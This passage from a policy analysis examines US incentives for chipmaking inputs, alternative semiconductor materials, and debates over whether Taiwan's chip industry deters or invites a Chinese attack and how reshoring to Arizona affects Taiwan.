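The Task Force proposes about $4.5 billion in incentives for three of the supply chain's less prominent inputs. Based on a McKinsey analysis, it estimates that this would attract another $20 billion in private investment.

| Input | Public cost | Expected private investment | Jobs supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking chemicals | about $3 billion | up to $17 billion | 15,600 |
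| Circuit board assembly for AI servers | $900 million | $1.6 billion | up to 8,200 |
| IC substrates | $750 million | over $2 billion | up to 14,000 |

The chemicals money would cover up to a quarter of the initial investment in as many as 50 plants, with a limit of $300 million for the most expensive ones. The goal is to make cleaning chemicals, etchants and photoresists in the United States by 2030. The Task Force suggests Japan as a partner because its companies lead in photoresists and it has agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States.

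For circuit boards, grants would pay up to 35 percent of the cost of five to seven assembly plants, which would move 5 to 10 percent of the world's server board assembly to the United States. China supplies 30 percent of American circuit board imports, and the Task Force would reduce that dependence partly through its proposed loans for board factories abroad. The substrate money would extend the chip tax credit to substrate plants.

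The job figures deserve some caution. Substrate plants would support nearly as many jobs as chemical plants with about a seventh of the investment.

The plan is a sensible and cheap way to reduce dependence on China. A fab in Phoenix has to stop if it runs out of an etching chemical, and the plan's $3 billion cost is less than a sixth of the price of one new fab. The plan does less to reduce dependence on Taiwan. The Task Force points out Taiwan's large role in advanced packaging, but none of its three priorities covers packaging or high-bandwidth memory. Even if the whole plan succeeded, at least 90 percent of server board assembly would remain abroad.

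Private investment may do more than the Task Force's incentives. Under the January 2026 US-Taiwan trade deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion directly in the United States. The Department of Commerce says a further $250 billion is meant to bring over other critical parts of the chip supply chain. The second sum alone is more than 50 times what the Task Force proposes to spend. But these are pledges, and suppliers will want to see enough large customers in Arizona before they build there.

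### Materials beyond silicon

In his December 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Andre Slonopas argues that silicon is reaching its physical limits and that the US government should help move other materials from the laboratory into commercial production. The industry has changed materials before. The first transistors, in 1947, used germanium, which lost efficiency as it heated up. Silicon worked better at high temperatures and began to replace germanium in 1954.

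Slonopas writes that silicon is poor at producing light, handling high power and processing high-frequency signals. Compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements, do these things better. He also recommends organic semiconductors, which are carbon-based and cheap to apply as thin films, and metal-halide perovskites, which combine metals and halogens with other organic and inorganic components. China has invested in several of these materials. It also controls about 99 percent of the world's gallium and 70 percent of the world's refined indium, which are used in many compound semiconductors.

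This is a good case for public support in communications, power grids and defense electronics, but a weak one for AI processors, which mainly switch billions of transistors on and off. None of the three weaknesses concerns that switching. A new material for logic would also need its own machines and design software, and years of practice, before its yields could compete with silicon's.

Compound semiconductors matter for the rest of an AI data center. The optical transceivers that carry data between servers use lasers made from compounds of indium or gallium, and gallium-based chips can convert electricity with less waste. The Task Force considers transceivers critical and reports that American companies' share of the market for advanced optical receivers fell from 67 to 43 percent between 2017 and 2023, largely because of Chinese subsidies. Funding for compound semiconductors could help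 supply these parts fairly soon, since companies already make them in volume. Perovskite and organic chips are further from the market and would not shorten the wait for the Arizona plants.

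## Whether Taiwan's chips deter war and whether reshoring weakens Taiwan

American plants won't replace Taiwan's for years, so the supply of AI chips depends on peace between Taiwan and China, which claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Some writers think the chip industry invites an attack because China would like to own Taiwan's plants. Others think it prevents one because China needs the chips, a theory known as the silicon shield. Still others expect the United States to defend Taiwan because American companies need the chips. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one can count against another. If China learned to do without Taiwanese chips, it would have less reason to seize the plants but also less to lose from a war.

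*Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) credits the journalist Craig Addison with the idea of a "silicon shield", that Taiwan's chips deter war. Taiwan's leaders sometimes argue that the chips also give the United States a reason to protect Taiwan, according to Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a restrained US foreign policy. Its paper *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) adds that belief in the shield has probably helped keep Taiwan's defense spending low.

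### The fabs as a prize

In a 2023 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Asia Studies fellow David Sacks rejected the idea that China would attack Taiwan to seize its fabs. He argued that China wanted unification before the chip industry existed, so chips can't explain that goal. China also couldn't run captured fabs without equipment and technology from the United States and its allies, who would presumably refuse to help.

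Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, explain why the fabs are hard to capture in working order. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs for its most advanced chips, and many of the chemicals come from Japan. Japan gained oil when it seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War, but a captured fab would still need constant deliveries from countries hostile to its new owner. Pham and Scholten argue that China would have a reason to invade if TSMC could make its chips with Taiwanese inputs alone.

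Some Chinese writers have still seen the fabs as worth taking. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, cites Chen Wenling, a well-known economist and former government research official, who called in June 2022 for seizing TSMC to protect China's industrial security. McKinney grants that such examples may not settle the matter. But deterrence depends on whether China's leaders believe the fabs would be useless to them, and Sacks gives no evidence about that.

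China could also gain from an attack that destroyed the fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggested in Lawfare in August 2025 that Beijing might see an offensive as its best chance both to achieve unification and to cut off American AI companies' chips. Sacks's point about captured fabs doesn't rule this out, because the United States would lose the chips whether or not China could make any. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most to Beijing. But as AI becomes more important, China has more to gain from cutting off the supply, and American fabs and packaging plants would reduce that gain.

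### China's proposed limits on foreign foundries

Sherry Hsiao's September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations offers newer evidence about China's motives. Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made by foreign foundries, including TSMC. Hsiao argues that if Xi Jinping wanted Taiwan for its fabs, separating China's AI industry from them would work against that goal.

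This evidence is weaker than it looks. It comes from a Financial Times report that Reuters could not immediately verify, according to The Express Tribune's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026). The regulators were asking companies how to keep Chinese technology and start-ups out of Western hands, and the foundry rule was one of several ideas. Beijing could want the rule whatever it thinks of Taiwan, because companies that order chips from TSMC have to send it their designs and because the rule would guarantee orders for Chinese foundries.

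In October 2026 China published a draft list of technologies banned or restricted from export. It includes design technologies for AI chips that use advanced packaging, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

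China also has little access to advanced chips left to lose. US and allied export controls already restrict its supply and have sped up its existing drive for self-reliance, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. In June 2026 Taiwan was considering restrictions on AI chip sales to all customers in mainland China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026).

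A country that expects to lose its supplier has good reason to build its own industry, and even more reason if it is planning a war that would shut the supplier down. The proposed rule is therefore some evidence that China doesn't count on capturing working fabs, but not that an attack has become less likely.

### China's need for Taiwanese chips

Sacks accepts part of the silicon shield theory. He agrees that losing Taiwan's chips would devastate China's economy, and that this helps deter war. But the threat of that damage doesn't reduce China's desire to control Taiwan, and he expects China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. On this view, chips can delay a war that China would otherwise choose to start, without preventing one that its leaders think they have to fight.

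The Atlantic Council's *Relying on old enemies* (2023) presents the shield as a stronger deterrent. It describes an "uneasy economic equilibrium," based on Taiwanese chips and Taiwanese electronics companies' investments in China, that has restrained Beijing. It also found that China was becoming more dependent on these ties as its economy slowed and foreign companies moved factories elsewhere. But China's restraint has other possible causes, such as the risk of a failed invasion or of war with the United States, and the absence of a war doesn't show which mattered.

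China depended heavily on foreign chips when Sacks wrote. It reportedly met about 16 percent of its own demand, against an official target of 40 percent by 2020, and imported more than $400 billion worth a year, though not all from Taiwan. But export controls have already cut off many of the AI chips that China would lose in a war. The remaining deterrent is mostly the risk of losing chips for phones, cars and other ordinary products.

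Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. If he is right, each new export control slightly weakens the deterrent effect of Taiwan's chips, because China loses less by fighting if it expects to lose the chips anyway. Washington may still judge that slowing Chinese AI is worth the added risk. Reshoring affects China's calculation much less, because a fab in Arizona doesn't make China less dependent on Taiwan unless TSMC builds it in place of one that would have served Chinese customers.

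### Why the United States might defend Taiwan

Hsiao argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Xi has tied his legacy to unification and would want it even if Taiwan had no economic value. In May 2026 he warned Trump of conflict if the two countries mishandled the Taiwan question. Taiwan's value to the United States has grown with the AI industry, which depends on Taiwanese suppliers. Hsiao mainly recommends that Washington use this dependence to make a business case for stability in the Taiwan Strait, both at home and to Beijing.

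The case should be easier to make in the United States than in China. If Beijing's interest in Taiwan isn't based on economics, as Hsiao says, warning of economic losses won't change that interest. The warning could still persuade Chinese leaders that the United States has too much at stake to stay out of a war, but it would also remind them how much they could damage American AI by attacking.

Others go further than Hsiao. Benard and Feith of the Hudson Institute think tank argue in The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) that a country trying to win the AI race "can't allow its chief rival to control the industrial base" behind it. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in a November 2026 article for Foreign Affairs, CFR's magazine. The State Department responded by praising Taiwan's economy and TSMC's investment in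 the United States, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

Lyle Goldstein, who has directed the Asia program at Defense Priorities, thinks this line of argument is dangerous. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026), he welcomes TSMC's Arizona fabs but warns that they could help draw the United States into a war. He writes that the investment may come to seem like "a large bribe" to make Washington protect the island. In his view, guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan doesn't justify war with a nuclear-armed China that cares far more than the United States does about the outcome.

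Goldstein argues that fabs in Arizona increase America's stake in Taiwan, though he accepts that in theory they make the United States less dependent on foreign suppliers. He has a point for now, because the Arizona fabs rely on Taiwan for most advanced packaging and for the research behind each new process. If a war stopped that research, the fabs could go on making existing types of chip but would fall behind. The more TSMC builds in Arizona, the more American industry depends on the company's survival in Taiwan, at least until TSMC can develop new processes in Arizona.

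Goldstein's strongest point is that even a successful American defense of Taiwan would probably not keep the fabs running, since they need a steady supply of power, chemicals and foreign parts. The chips are therefore a poor reason to join a war that has already begun, though they are a good reason to prevent one. Hsiao is concerned with prevention, so the two disagree less than they appear to. Their positions still conflict, because a threat to defend Taiwan deters China only if China believes it, which is unlikely if Washington has ruled out fighting.

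The United States also has reasons other than chips to support Taiwan. Templeman (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, describes Taiwan as a symbol of the American commitment to peace in the region, and US support as a costly signal of that commitment. Taiwan is also a democracy. The United States opposed a military takeover of Taiwan long before AI companies needed TSMC, and would still have an interest in preventing one if factories in Arizona could make every chip those companies use.

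### The $10 trillion estimate

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war could cost $10 trillion. According to the Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable. AI can make it unstoppable*, that is 10 percent of the world's 2024 GDP and far more than the cost of the war in Ukraine or the COVID pandemic. Huang describes the scenario as a war between the United States and China, and attributes the damage mainly to a long halt in making and shipping chips.

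The estimate assumes that the United States fights, so it shows what preventing the war is worth, not how much the country would save by fighting. It is also a poor guide to smaller crises, such as a short blockade, which would do less damage but may be more likely.

The whole world would bear the loss, but American taxpayers pay for the CHIPS Act. If the United States bore a quarter of the loss, roughly its share of world output, it would lose $2.5 trillion. Fabs that prevented a tenth of that would save the country $250 billion. Subsidies of about $110 billion would then pay off for Americans only if the chance of war were above 44 percent, compared with 11 percent when the benefits to all countries are counted. This is a reason to ask allies to share the cost of spare capacity. But the calculation omits the protection the fabs also provide against earthquakes, typhoons and droughts in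 Taiwan, which Huang lists as further risks to the chip supply.

### What reshoring does to Taiwan

Huang argues that reshoring protects the United States from a war over Taiwan, but that it could also make Taiwan poorer and easier for China to pressure, and give Washington less reason to defend it. Other companies may also see the American effort as a sign that Taiwan is unsafe and invest elsewhere.

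The economic harm has not appeared so far. In April 2023 an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2023) warned that American efforts to move chipmaking could cripple Taiwan's economy. Two and a half years later the economy was still performing strongly because of worldwide demand for chips and electronics, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025). Taiwan was exporting more goods to the United States than to China for the first time in over two decades, and the commission found that this shift had made China's economic pressure less effective. That is the opposite of what Huang feared, although the AI boom may be hiding some of the harm from moving production abroad.

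Taiwan may have trouble staffing more fabs at home. Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026) reports that Glenn Tiffert of the Hoover Institution said in September 2026 that Taiwan's chip industry was growing faster than its supply of engineers. He warned against becoming a "one-trick pony", as Detroit did with cars, and argued that Taiwan could spread production among the United States, Japan and Europe without losing its position.

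The damage to trust is harder to measure. Huang reports that China uses reshoring to spread the idea that the United States wants to hollow out Taiwan and then abandon it. Chinese state media still use this language. When Taiwan was considering limits on AI chip sales in June 2026, a mainland expert told Global Times that Taiwan risked becoming a "hollowed-out island". The Global Taiwan Brief (2025) found a growing belief in Taiwan that the United States is an untrustworthy partner. That finding dates from March 2025, before TSMC announced its latest $100 billion for Arizona, so reshoring is probably only one of the causes.

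The usual reply to the dilemma is that Taiwan will keep the newest manufacturing processes and most of the capacity. In 2023 Sacks expected the United States to rely on Taiwan for decades. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that Feith, speaking in Taipei in June 2026, called Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future.

TSMC's current plans support this for the rest of the decade, since it should start making A14 chips in Taiwan before it makes the previous generation, 2-nanometer chips, in Arizona. However, the Arizona plan includes a research center, which goes beyond what TSMC had promised when Sacks wrote.

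Taiwan's government also limits what TSMC may take abroad. In 2025 its policy was to keep foreign fabs at least one generation behind those at home, and officials discussed widening the gap to two. TSMC's schedule fits the one-generation limit. A strict two-generation limit would delay 2-nanometer production in Arizona until Taiwan had moved beyond A14. This would preserve more of America's reason to defend Taiwan, but it would do so by keeping American AI companies exposed to the war that both governments want to prevent.

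The dilemma is therefore mostly a problem for the 2030s, when the later Arizona fabs open. Even then, closer ties may partly make up for lower dependence. The Stimson Center expects the US and Taiwanese chip industries to become more interdependent under Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on secure chip supply chains. Taiwan's status in the agreement also shows the limits of American support, because the State Department lists it as a "Non-Signatory Participant", separate from the 25 signatories.

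Huang suggests Washington could address the danger more directly by promising to defend Taiwan or by spending more on Taiwan's own forces. Goldstein's argument counts against the promise, but stronger Taiwanese forces would deter China without committing Americans to fight. Feith, who wants the United States to protect Taiwan's place in AI, also worries that Taiwan might invest too little in asymmetric defense, meaning relatively cheap weapons, such as mines and mobile missiles, that can inflict heavy losses on an invader.
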